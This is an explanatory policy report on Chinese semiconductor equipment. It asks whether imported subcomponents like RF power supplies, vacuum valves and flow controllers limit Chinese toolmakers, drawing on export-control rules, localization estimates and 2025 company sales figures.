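# Are subcomponents the binding constraint on Chinese chipmaking tool independence?

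## What would make one input the binding constraint on Chinese chipmaking?

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon carrying up to billions of transistors, the tiny switches that computers use to calculate. Factories called fabs make chips on silicon discs, using machines that few companies can build. China has many fabs and a growing group of companies that make such machines, but its most advanced fabs still depend on foreign machines. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run advanced AI, and of the machines that make those chips. The Netherlands and Japan, where the other big machine suppliers are based, have added their own restrictions.

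Under these restrictions China makes few AI chips. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts Chinese production in 2026 at 1–2% of what American companies produce. Analysts disagree about what limits production. Chinese companies now sell many kinds of chipmaking machine, but the machines contain imported valves, power supplies, lenses and lasers, and one view is that these parts are the binding constraint. Assessing that view requires knowing how a fab works, who supplies it, and what it means for one input among hundreds to be the binding constraint.

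### The path of a wafer

A wafer is a thin, polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab builds circuits on it in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* outlines this cycle. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material. Photoresist, a coating that reacts to light, goes on top. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. Developing the photoresist then leaves gaps that follow the pattern, and an etch tool cuts through them into the film below. Cleaning tools remove the leftover photoresist and residue. At some stages, an ion implanter shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. The fab builds the transistors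 first, then the metal wiring that connects them.

*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for the Dutch toolmaker ASML, explains that lithography determines how small the transistors can be. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced scanners use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only ASML sells them, and it has never shipped one to China. The best scanners Chinese fabs can obtain are immersion DUV, which send deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nm through a film of water. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a figure such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and smaller figures mean more advanced processes.

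Fabs check wafers throughout production. *Chip Manufacturing 101*, published by KLA, an American company that specialises in measurement tools, separates inspection, which looks for defects and contamination, from metrology, which checks whether lines, films and etched shapes have the right dimensions. A chip goes through more than a thousand process steps, and many of the defects that matter are smaller than 10 nm. Production takes months, so if a fab left the checking to the end, an etch tool that drifted out of adjustment could ruin every wafer that passed through it in the meantime. Small losses also add up over a thousand steps, lowering the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

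Finished wafers go to another plant, where machines cut them into individual chips, test them and package the good ones. An AI chip shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from separate fabs.

### Fab, toolmaker, subcomponent supplier

A typical fab has 1,200 tools, at several million dollars each, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. It costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. IAPS estimates that tools make up 70–80% of a new fab's cost, and that prices range from $5–10 million for many machines to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner.

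Toolmakers are the companies that design and assemble chipmaking tools. Five of them hold 80–85% of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. That estimate comes from *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee by McGuire (2025), who helped to design American technology controls in government and wants them tightened. China's toolmakers are much smaller but growing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 their share of world sales rose from under 3% to almost 9% in etching and cleaning tools and from 2% to 7% in deposition tools, but hardly changed in lithography.

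A subcomponent is a part or subsystem that goes into a chipmaking tool, and toolmakers buy many of them from specialists. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Critical Subsystems and Components Market* lists the main families: devices that meter gases and liquids, vacuum valves and pumps, radio-frequency power supplies, optics, chillers, wafer-handling robots, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by electrical attraction.

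An etch tool uses most of these subcomponents at once. A robot puts the wafer into a chamber, and pumps remove the air. Flow controllers meter gas into the chamber, and the radio-frequency supply turns it into a plasma that etches away the exposed film. The chuck and chiller keep the wafer flat and at the right temperature throughout. If the power wavers, the etch comes out too deep in places, and if a valve sheds particles, they contaminate the wafer. These defects matter more at smaller process nodes, so a subcomponent can be good enough at 28 nm and useless at 7 nm, even though catalogues use the same name for the versions suited to each.

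CSET warned in 2021 that a toolmaker without specialised subcomponents is in the same position as a fab without tools. Toolmakers outside China also depend on foreign subcomponents, and no country today could equip an advanced fab entirely from its own suppliers. The light sources in ASML's scanners come from Cymer in California, and McGuire told the subcommittee that the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron contain subcomponents that only American firms make.

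### What governments can restrict

Export controls can act on any of these layers. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, sort the American controls by whether the item, the buyer, the use or the service triggers the need for a licence. Countrywide controls apply to the item, so nobody in China may receive an advanced etch tool, for example, without a licence, which Washington seldom grants. The Entity List names buyers, including Huawei, the fab operator SMIC and the toolmaker Naura, and exporters need a licence to send them even goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. End-use controls let an item go to a fab that makes older chips but not to one that makes advanced chips. Limits on servicing bar American companies and citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, so all the American toolmakers stopped maintaining their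 tools in advanced fabs there. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the rule to cover certain foreign tools that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as every modern tool does in practice.

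That last rule exempts 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. The Dutch government bans exports of EUV scanners to China and requires licences for the more advanced immersion machines, and Japan has required licences for 23 categories of tool since July 2023, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. But when McGuire testified in November 2025, allied firms could still service tools inside advanced Chinese fabs and sell most subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, still listed both kinds of trade among the gaps in the controls in April 2026. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It was still a proposal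 in early December 2026, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

### A model of the binding constraint

An input is the binding constraint on some outcome if more of it would raise the outcome while more of any other input would not. The simplest model with this property treats production as a recipe with fixed proportions. Suppose that a fab has the amount x₁ of input 1, x₂ of input 2 and so on, and that each wafer uses up a₁ of input 1 and a₂ of input 2. Output is then

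Q = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Each fraction is the number of wafers that one input would allow if everything else were plentiful, and the smallest fraction decides.

Take an invented fab with ten scanners, each able to make 100,000 exposures a month. If a wafer needs 50 exposures, lithography allows 1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 wafers a month. Give the other tools some spare capacity and double one input at a time:

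| Input | Wafers a month this input allows | Output if the fab doubles this input alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Measurement | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Deposition | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| Etch | 30,000 | 20,000 |

If a fab has enough scanners for 20,000 wafers and enough measurement capacity for 24,000, lithography is the binding constraint. Doubling the number of scanners would raise output by only a fifth, because measurement would then limit the fab to 24,000 wafers. There may also be no binding constraint in the strict sense. If measurement capacity were also 20,000 wafers, doubling either input alone would not raise output, and the fab would have to expand both.

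Subcomponents affect chip output through the tools they go into, so a subcomponent can be the binding constraint on a toolmaker without limiting chip output. For example, a toolmaker might have the staff and floor space to assemble 100 etch tools a year, each needing four radio-frequency power supplies. If it could get only 240 power supplies, it would be limited to 60 tools. But if the fab buying those tools already had surplus etch capacity, another 40 would not increase its wafer output. Evidence that Chinese toolmakers are short of a part therefore does not settle whether China is short of chips because of it.

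### Where the model is too rigid

Real fabs can often replace one input with more of another. If a scanner is too coarse to print the finest layers in one exposure, a fab can print each of them in several, a technique called multipatterning. The fixed-proportions model leaves out this option and gives an output of zero. If ten of the 50 layers in the invented fab now need four exposures each, a wafer takes 40 + (10 × 4) = 80 exposures, and the same scanners get through 12,500 wafers a month instead of 20,000. The extra steps also cause more defects. If each wafer holds 60 large chips and the yield falls from 60% to 40%, monthly output drops from 720,000 good chips to 300,000.

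Chinese fabs have used multipatterning on immersion scanners instead of EUV. A 7 nm chip involves more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which must be doubled or quadrupled on an immersion scanner. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with EUV. The extra exposures alone would add only about 15–45%, so the estimate must also allow for other losses. For SMIC's 5 nm process, the paper cites costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields as low as 20%. Multipatterning also requires more etching and deposition, and Chinese companies have gained the most ground in the tools for those steps.

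Yield also fits the model badly because it multiplies output instead of setting a separate ceiling. In the invented fab, raising yield from 40% to 50% would lift output from 300,000 chips to 375,000 with no additional scanners, even though lithography still limits the number of wafers. Better know-how will nearly always raise output, so the useful question is how much it could add.

The binding input can also change over time, so the one that binds in 2026 may not be the one that binds in 2029. A fab that has stockpiled spare parts is not affected immediately when a supplier cuts it off. By McGuire's figures, Chinese buyers took about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, compared with 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Purchases on that scale postpone the effect of any later ban.

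### The candidates

The case for subcomponents has support in Congress. India Weekly reported that in February 2026 senior House members wrote to the administration asking for countrywide controls on every tool and subcomponent that China cannot make itself. Subcomponents have four main rivals as the binding constraint.

- Lithography: Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners and no domestic equal to ASML's immersion machines, and CSET still calls this the critical constraint.
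- Metrology and inspection: a fab that cannot see its defects cannot remove them, and McGuire gives American and allied firms the whole market for the most advanced of these tools.
- Know-how: the skill of making hundreds of steps work together comes from running production, and TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* names the lack of such feedback between fabs and toolmakers as the core bottleneck at advanced nodes.
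- HBM: an AI processor is of little use without memory, so a shortage there could cap output even if the fabs that make processors had everything they wanted.

### Three outcomes, and perhaps three answers

People often mean different things by China's "chip independence". One is current output, the number of AI chips that China can make with the tools it has already installed. For this, subcomponents matter mainly as spare parts, and the foreign engineers who fit them matter at least as much. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without foreign servicing. Both want that servicing banned, so they have a reason to rate its importance highly. American toolmakers stopped servicing China's advanced fabs after the 2022 controls,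 and the fabs kept working, but with help from Japanese and Dutch firms that stayed.

Expansion, by contrast, means adding advanced capacity with whatever foreign tools and subcomponents China can still buy. A Chinese fab does not need a Chinese etch tool if it can import one, and a Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier of power supplies may find a Japanese one. McGuire points out that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subcomponents from several vendors, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest sources. The binding constraint on expansion is the scarcest input that China can neither make nor obtain. Which input that is depends heavily on export controls, and a change in Dutch or Japanese policy could change it overnight.

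The claim that subcomponents are the binding constraint is strongest when the goal is full independence, which means building and running an advanced fab with no foreign tools, subcomponents or servicing. Every tool then needs a complete set of domestic parts, because imports can no longer fill a gap, and a single missing valve leaves the tool unfinished. A Chinese etch tool that sells and performs well still falls short of full independence if its power supply comes from abroad. Deposition and etch tools also use the same families of pumps, flow controllers and power supplies, so one weak family can hold up several kinds of tool at once.

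The same strictness makes the claim harder to prove. When many inputs fall short at once, supplying just one changes nothing, as with the two tied inputs in the invented fab. If China lacked good enough scanners and inspection tools, perfect domestic valves would not give it an independent fab.

The lens and light source of a scanner are subcomponents, so anyone who says that lithography is the constraint could be counted, by definition, as agreeing that subcomponents are. One way to separate the two claims is to ask whether Chinese toolmakers could build a competitive immersion scanner if they had free access to every foreign subcomponent. If they could, the obstacle is subcomponents, and if not, it is the design and assembly of the machine. The American Enterprise Institute leans towards the second answer. It wants controls on whole scanners before controls on their parts, arguing that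 putting a scanner together from separate parts is much harder and slower than buying one. CSET's 2021 analysis gave weight to both, listing subcomponents alongside engineers' unwritten know-how and years of refinement with demanding customers.

China was still far from full independence in late 2025. McGuire told the subcommittee that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably reach no better than 90 nm, a process that first went on sale in 2004. That estimate is for Chinese-made tools, many of which contain foreign subcomponents.

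## How much of a Chinese-made tool still comes from abroad?

Chinese toolmakers still import most of the specialised equipment that goes into their machines. *Revolutionizing China's semiconductor supply chain*, an article by the French market research firm Yole Group, estimated that Chinese suppliers would provide 13.5% of the subsystems that Chinese toolmakers and fabs used in 2024. That share was worth $391 million, which implies total purchases of about $2.9 billion, including about $2.5 billion from foreign companies. Less than six years earlier, the Chinese share had been barely a few per cent.

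The estimate covers complete units such as pumps and power supplies. Chinese companies do better in the metalwork around these units. *Low Localization of Semiconductor Parts Holds Huge Investment Opportunities* (2024), a Chinese stockbroker's note, explains that toolmakers design most machined parts themselves and contract out the work, so a local workshop has only one customer to satisfy. Many toolmakers and fabs must approve a general-purpose part, which takes much longer. The same note put toolmakers' worldwide spending on parts and materials at about $49 billion in 2024. Worldwide tool sales were about $101 billion in 2023, so parts and materials make up roughly half the price of a tool.

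### Inside an etch tool

The radio-frequency power supply is the part of an etch tool with the best data. It consists of a generator, which produces alternating current, usually at 2 to 60 megahertz (Zhu and Zhang, 2024, *Semiconductor RF Power Supplies*), and a matching network, which passes the current to the chamber. The plasma's electrical resistance shifts whenever the gas, pressure or power changes. If the network does not adjust, some of the power reflects back to the generator and the plasma weakens. Memory chips make this harder, because some need holes 70 times as deep as they are wide. To drive charged atoms to the bottom, the supply has to send synchronized pulses at several frequencies and correct them within microseconds, according to the annual report of Hengyunchang (2026), a leading Chinese maker of these supplies.

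Foreign companies had nearly 88% of the Chinese market for radio-frequency power supplies in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Hengyunchang cites. Chinese companies had less than 12%, roughly five percentage points more than in 2023, when their share was under 7% according to Hengyunchang's share prospectus (2025).

Percentages like these are rare for other parts, so most of the right-hand column below is based on Yole's 2024 descriptions. Chinese suppliers have probably made progress since then. The foreign suppliers listed are prominent examples, in no particular order.

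| Part | Foreign suppliers | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan), Pfeiffer (Germany) | No percentage; Yole Group expected Chinese firms to start competing on price soon |
| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Chinese firms already cheaper in isolation valves; transfer valves for the most advanced processes hard to find in China |
| Gas flow controllers | Horiba, Fujikin (Japan), MKS (US) | Hard to find for the most advanced processes |
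| Radio-frequency power | MKS, Advanced Energy (US), Hüttinger (Germany), Daihen (Japan) | Under 12% of the Chinese market in 2024 (Hengyunchang) |
| Electrostatic chuck | Shinko Electric, NGK Insulators (Japan) | Hard to find for the most advanced processes |
| Wafer-handling robot | Brooks Automation (US), Rorze (Japan) | No percentage; price competition expected soon |
| Ceramic chamber parts | Kyocera (Japan), CoorsTek (US) | No separate estimate |

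Some parts sold by Chinese suppliers are foreign or contain foreign components. Hengyunchang makes its own power supplies, but it resells pumps from a Japanese and a German brand and flow controllers from two Japanese brands. Its power supplies contain capacitors, chips and other electronics, and the company is still testing a version that uses only Chinese components. Chinese-made power supplies therefore have less Chinese content than their market share suggests.

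No single country makes everything in the table. *Critical Subsystems* (2019), an article from the trade association SEMI, attributes 44% of world subsystem revenue in 2018 to North American companies, 26% to European companies and 24% to Japanese companies, leaving 6% for everyone else, including China. American companies also accounted for 77% of the subsystems made in China, so a part being made there is a poor guide to who controls it. These figures are old, but they show why the United States would need its allies' help to cut off China's supply. Together, the three regions could have stopped almost all of it.

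### Why the parts are hard to replace

The corrosive gases in an etch chamber attack the chamber walls and valve seals as well as the wafer. A ceramic part that wears slightly too fast sheds particles and traces of metal onto the wafer. A new supplier therefore has to match the original part's purity and surface finish, not just its dimensions.

Parts also drift with use. If an etch step removes 100 nm of film and the depth rises in proportion to the gas flow, a flow controller that delivers 2% too much after six months makes every hole 2 nm too deep. The layer underneath may be only a few nanometres thick. The controller's reading still shows the intended flow, so the fab discovers the fault only when it measures wafers. A part's lifetime also takes a long time to establish, because accelerated laboratory tests only roughly imitate conditions in a fab. The best evidence that a pump can survive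 three years of corrosive gas is a pump that has already done so.

A fab also runs the same step in many chambers at once, and wafers from all of them have to come out alike. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of etch depth within one chamber and σ₂ the standard deviation between chambers, the overall spread is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

If the variation within each chamber and the variation between chambers (σ₂) are both 0.5 nm, the overall spread is about 0.7 nm. If a new power supply behaves slightly differently from unit to unit and raises σ₂ to 1 nm, the overall spread grows to 1.1 nm, even though each chamber is as steady as before. A supplier can therefore make one excellent prototype and still fail, because the fab needs hundreds of identical copies.

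Fabs guard against all this with a rule called exact copy, which requires every tool running a proven process to have the same setup. Under this rule, according to Hengyunchang, customers assess a new supplier, inspect its factory, test samples and request changes, then test the finished part in production. Because a wafer takes months to finish, a fab may wait that long to find out whether the first batch made with the new part yielded as well as earlier ones. If the supplier later alters the design, some of the testing starts again. The fab has little to gain from qualifying a new supplier, since the part is a small share of the tool's price and a bad one can spoil weeks of output.

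Development is slow and expensive too. Advanced Energy took 15 years, from 2008 to 2023, to get from its third generation of radio-frequency power supplies to its fifth. MKS spent an average of $286 million a year on research across all its products from 2023 to 2025. Hengyunchang spent 80 million yuan (about $11 million) in 2025. The market for these supplies is small by the standards of the chip industry. Zhu and Zhang valued worldwide sales to chip toolmakers at $726 million in 2022.

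Export controls have given Chinese buyers a reason to buy from local suppliers. Yole's analysts found that Chinese fabs and toolmakers wanted a local second source in case foreign supply stopped at short notice, not for patriotic reasons. These buyers now give local suppliers very fast feedback. China had no makers of ozone gas generators until recently, but it had several by 2024. Hengyunchang mass-produces power supplies for 7–14 nm processes, and customers are testing a model for 5 nm and below.

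### Localization rates for whole tools

China's progress looks faster in whole tools than in subcomponents. The most widely reported localization rate for 2025 is 35%, compared with a government target of 30%. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) traced the figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which put the 2024 rate at 25%. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives a breakdown by type of tool. In *China Semicap*, Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) at the broker Bernstein calculated much lower rates for 2025 from the market for wafer fab equipment.

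| Type of tool | Industry association, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Bernstein (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 35% | 21% |
| Etch | over 40% | 31% (dry etch only) |
| Deposition | over 40% | 27% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | low single digits |

Other estimates are close to Bernstein's. Huatai Securities put the Chinese share at 21% in the second quarter of 2025 and forecast 23% for the whole year, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025). Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a figure of 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% for 2030. Zhou and Li (2026), analysts at a Chinese broker, expected 22%.

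The gap probably arises because the sources calculate the share differently, although the news reports on the association's figure do not explain its method. Li and Gao, in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, describe the figure as the share of equipment "used", whereas Tom's Hardware calls it a share of fab purchases. The association may be counting machines while the brokers count money. Because Chinese tools tend to be cheaper, that alone could produce the gap. If a fab buys 35 Chinese tools at $3 million each and 65 foreign tools at $6 million each, Chinese companies supply 35% of the machines but receive only 21% of the money.

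Another possibility is that the association includes more kinds of equipment. Tom's Hardware notes that most of the 18% in lithography consists of tools for packaging and for older chips. Bernstein counts only tools for making wafers, which excludes packaging machines and lowers the lithography figure to low single digits. Timing also matters, because an order from 2025 may not reach the toolmaker's accounts until 2026. Lin and colleagues mention such delays at Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools.

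A rough check supports the lower estimates, at least by value. *Challenges and Opportunities for Semiconductor Equipment Facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the five largest foreign toolmakers' shares of the Chinese market: 27.4% for Applied Materials, 16.2% for Tokyo Electron, 14.8% for Lam Research, 10.1% for ASML and 6.8% for KLA. These add up to 75.3%, which leaves 24.7% for Chinese toolmakers and all smaller foreign ones. The Chinese share must therefore have been below the 25% that the association reported for 2024.

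Whichever rate is right, it counts a tool as wholly Chinese even if the pumps, valves and power supply are all imported. Of each $100 that Chinese fabs spend on tools, about $21 goes to Chinese toolmakers. If half of that pays for parts, and the foreign share of the parts is as high as Yole's estimate for subsystems, about $9 goes abroad and $12 stays in China. The amount sent abroad is actually smaller, since Chinese workshops make much of the metalwork. Chinese content is therefore between 12% and 21% of the fabs' spending, well below the headline rate of 35%.

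The share of equipment that fabs buy from Chinese companies will probably keep rising whether or not toolmakers switch to Chinese parts. Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025 fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Toolmakers can meet that demand with imported subcomponents as long as they can get them.

Chinese companies are also weaker in advanced tools than the averages suggest. Advanced chips depend on atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. In 2024 Chinese companies had less than 1% of world sales of tools for this technique, according to CSET, far below their share of deposition tools as a whole.

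### The case for controlling subcomponents

Most advocates of restricting subcomponents do not call them the binding constraint. In a 2021 study, CSET treated them as one of five things that could speed up Chinese toolmaking. It advised the United States and its allies to control their export so that China could not skip years of costly development by importing them. Its examples were light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for scanners, and did not include the pumps and valves of an etch tool.

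McGuire went further in November 2025, telling the House subcommittee that sales by Japanese and other allied suppliers had significantly weakened the American ban on selling subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers. He proposed applying the foreign direct product rule to all of those toolmakers, which would block allied parts and end American suppliers' disadvantage. But he treated these sales as one loophole among several. He listed countrywide controls on whole tools first, and said China could not make advanced chips at all without deep-ultraviolet scanners.

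The lawmakers' letter of February 2026 also gives only partial support to the idea that subcomponents are the binding constraint. Gregory Meeks and Brian Mast, the senior Democrat and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent it to the secretaries of state and commerce with six cosigners. The letter, published in full in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), warns that China is using American and allied subcomponents, "such as electrostatic chucks", to build its own tools and could eventually replace foreign ones entirely. The lawmakers want allies to adopt the countrywide controls by set deadlines. If allies miss them, Washington could ban American parts in their most critical tools for China. But the letter calls advanced lithography "the most important chokepoint in the supply chain". It also bases controls on whether China can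 make an item itself, which is a looser test than whether the item is a binding constraint, because China may have enough of a part it can't make.

Some of the strongest language about subcomponents comes from China. Ye and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of an industry alliance for chip parts, call them a chokehold on Chinese tools that the country urgently needs to break. They write that domestic suppliers still cannot provide the precision and proven reliability that toolmakers and fabs demand. The alliance would benefit from more funding for parts, but the judgement fits domestic suppliers' low market share in radio-frequency power.

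The case that subcomponents are the binding constraint is strongest when applied to a coordinated export ban. A fab can make up for the lack of EUV with extra exposures, but a toolmaker can't make up for a missing power supply by adding other parts. Companies in a handful of allied countries make most of the difficult parts, and a replacement can take years to qualify. If those countries all stopped selling to China, the ban would hurt even etch and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers have been most successful, and their rising market share would not protect them.

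### Does foreign mean scarce?

A high import share shows how much China could lose, but it doesn't show a shortage today. China's uneven progress across types of tool doesn't fit well with a general shortage of subcomponents. Etch and deposition tools rely heavily on vacuum, gas and radio-frequency parts, so a shortage of those parts should have held them back most, yet China has made the most progress in these tools. By Bernstein's figures, Chinese companies' sales in China grew by 37% in dry etch and 67% in deposition in 2025, although Washington had already barred American suppliers from selling to most of the big Chinese toolmakers. China has made about as little progress in the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it as it has in scanners, even though the coating and developing machines need no plasma. Lin and colleagues add that Chinese fabs have mainly wanted to replace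 American tools and have often been content to buy Japanese ones.

The accounts of Chinese parts makers also show little sign of a shortage, which would normally push prices up and fill order books. Fortune Precision (2026), which makes machined parts and gas delivery systems for chip tools, increased its sales by 17% in 2025 but made its first annual loss since its shares began trading. Its average price fell by 60% for mechanical and electromechanical parts and by 23% for gas delivery systems. These averages are revenue divided by sales volume, so part of the fall may reflect a shift towards simpler products, but a shortage of these parts still seems unlikely.

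Radio-frequency power is a better test, because China has so few suppliers. Hengyunchang's sales grew by two thirds in 2024, then slipped by 2% in 2025. Hengyunchang (2026) reported that first-quarter sales were 12% lower than a year earlier and profit had halved. The company attributes its weak 2025 sales to when fabs placed orders with its customers and to the pace of product testing. If toolmakers had been badly short of power supplies, a company already mass-producing them should have sold more. Toolmakers may have had enough foreign units in stock or on order, or they may have wanted models that Hengyunchang had not yet qualified. In the second case, a shortage of proven advanced power supplies could exist alongside weak sales of older ones, and the accounts do not separate the two.

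In the one reported case of foreign parts directly limiting a Chinese tool, late deliveries from Japan have held production of China's new immersion scanner to about five machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. For etch and deposition tools, the evidence up to 2026 suggests that dependence on foreign subcomponents is serious but does not generally limit expansion as long as allied companies keep selling them.

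Full independence is a harder standard because it requires a Chinese version of every essential part. Suppose a tool has 20 essential families of parts, each with a 95% chance of having a qualified Chinese version by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are ready is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An average such as Yole's 13.5% doesn't show which part will be ready last.

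Ye and colleagues count about 120 kinds of equipment on a production line for 28 nm logic chips and about 140 on a 14 nm line. An independent fab would need a working Chinese version of each.

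## Did cutting off American subcomponents stop Chinese toolmakers?

The United States restricted American parts for Chinese toolmakers in October 2022, and in December 2024 it barred most of the large toolmakers from buying American goods at all. Their sales still reached record levels in 2025, which suggests that American subcomponents were not a binding constraint with nothing to replace them. But the toolmakers could still buy parts from Japan and Europe, and they had spent years building up stocks, so the record sales are weaker evidence than they look.

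### What the controls covered

Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell critical subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers and send experts to advise them, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence for any goods that exporters knew would help to develop or produce certain kinds of chipmaking equipment, parts and components in China. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence, and none of its usual licence exceptions applied.

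The rule depended on what the exporter knew. A distributor that orders 500 vacuum gauges may not yet have a buyer for them, so the manufacturer can't tell whether they will end up in an etch tool or a food-packing machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised exporters to ask distributors for written assurances. It expected the new restrictions on supplying advanced fabs and toolmaking to bring only about 25 extra licence applications a year.

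In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) restricted sales to 140 more organisations, including Naura, the deposition specialist Piotech and the Shanghai subsidiary of ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools. By default, the Bureau refuses licences to supply these companies with American goods, even ordinary screws. The list also includes some makers of parts, such as Beijing Sevenstar Flowmeter, which makes gas flow controllers, so Chinese companies that make substitutes for American parts can lose access to the American components they use. The Bureau did not add AMEC, which, like Naura, is a leading Chinese maker of etch tools.

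The listing left a large gap for foreign-made parts. It covers American exports and some foreign goods with American content, but it covers a much wider range of foreign-made goods only if the buyer's entry is tagged "Footnote 5". The Bureau gave this tag to 16 organisations, mainly fabs and research centres, but not to Naura, Piotech, ACM Research or SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the Bureau thought likely to help Huawei. A Japanese company could therefore keep selling Naura power supplies made in Japan. According to McGuire, the only exception is parts specially designed for the tools that allied governments control countrywide.

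### Sales before and after

The 2022 rule did not visibly slow the toolmakers. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published just after the December 2024 listings, examined the five largest publicly traded Chinese makers of wafer-processing tools. Their combined sales had grown at an annual rate of 30% or more in each of the previous nine quarters, roughly the whole period since the rule.

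Chinese toolmakers kept growing after the listings. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, which draws on company filings and Nikkei Asia's analysis of them. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product.

| Toolmaker | Listed in December 2024? | Sales in 2025 | Earlier sales | Profitability |
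|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Yes | 27.1 billion yuan in nine months | 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020 | Gross margin down 2.8 points to 41.4% |
| Piotech | Yes | 4.2 billion yuan in nine months | Just over half as much a year earlier | First-half net profit down 27% |
| ACM Research | Shanghai subsidiary | $901 million | About $780 million in 2024 | Gross margin down 5.7 points to 44.4% |
| AMEC | No | 12.4 billion yuan | About 9.1 billion yuan in 2024 | Gross margin down 1.9 points to 39.2% |

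Much of Naura's growth since 2020 came before the listing, so its sales in the year before the listing are a better baseline than its 2020 sales. Rhodium Group found that Naura's sales had passed $1 billion in two of the four quarters before December 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, they averaged about $1.3 billion a quarter.

Comparing the three listed companies with AMEC, which was not listed, gives a rough check on the effect of the listing. If losing American parts had done immediate damage, the listed companies should have fared worse. AMEC's sales grew by 37%, while Piotech's grew much faster and ACM Research's grew by 15%. ACM Research's gross margin fell three times as far as AMEC's, but Naura's fell only slightly further than AMEC's. The four companies sell different tools, so these differences may have nothing to do with parts. AMEC was also affected by restrictions, because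 the 2022 rule covers suppliers to any Chinese toolmaker, listed or not.

Profit margins fell at all the major Chinese toolmakers. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that they were undercutting one another for orders that used to go to foreign companies. Piotech's profit fell because of the high cost of new products that customers were still testing. Neither explanation involves missing parts, but the fall in margins doesn't rule out that missing parts contributed. A 5% rise in costs would have lowered Naura's gross margin from 44.2% to about 41%, roughly the same effect as a 5% price cut. Replacing an American part with a more expensive Japanese one, and paying to redesign the tool around it, could therefore lower gross margin just as a price war would.

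### Did the parts not bind, or did they never run out?

The simplest explanation for the 2025 sales is that American subcomponents were not the binding constraint. The price war supports this explanation, since a company that can't build enough tools to fill its orders has little reason to cut prices. Late parts delayed the new immersion scanner, but they came from Japan, which had not cut China off. Hengyunchang's weak sales of power supplies in 2025 also suggest there was no shortage.

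Rising sales would not by themselves show that Chinese toolmakers have enough parts, because the controls changed demand as well as supply. A toolmaker sells as many tools as fabs order or as many as it can build, whichever is fewer. Suppose Chinese fabs order 100 tools a year from a company that could build 150. New controls cut off some of its parts, so it can build only 130. The same controls keep American tools out of Chinese fabs, and the company's orders rise to 180. Its sales grow by 30%, from 100 to 130, even though a shortage of parts now limits them.

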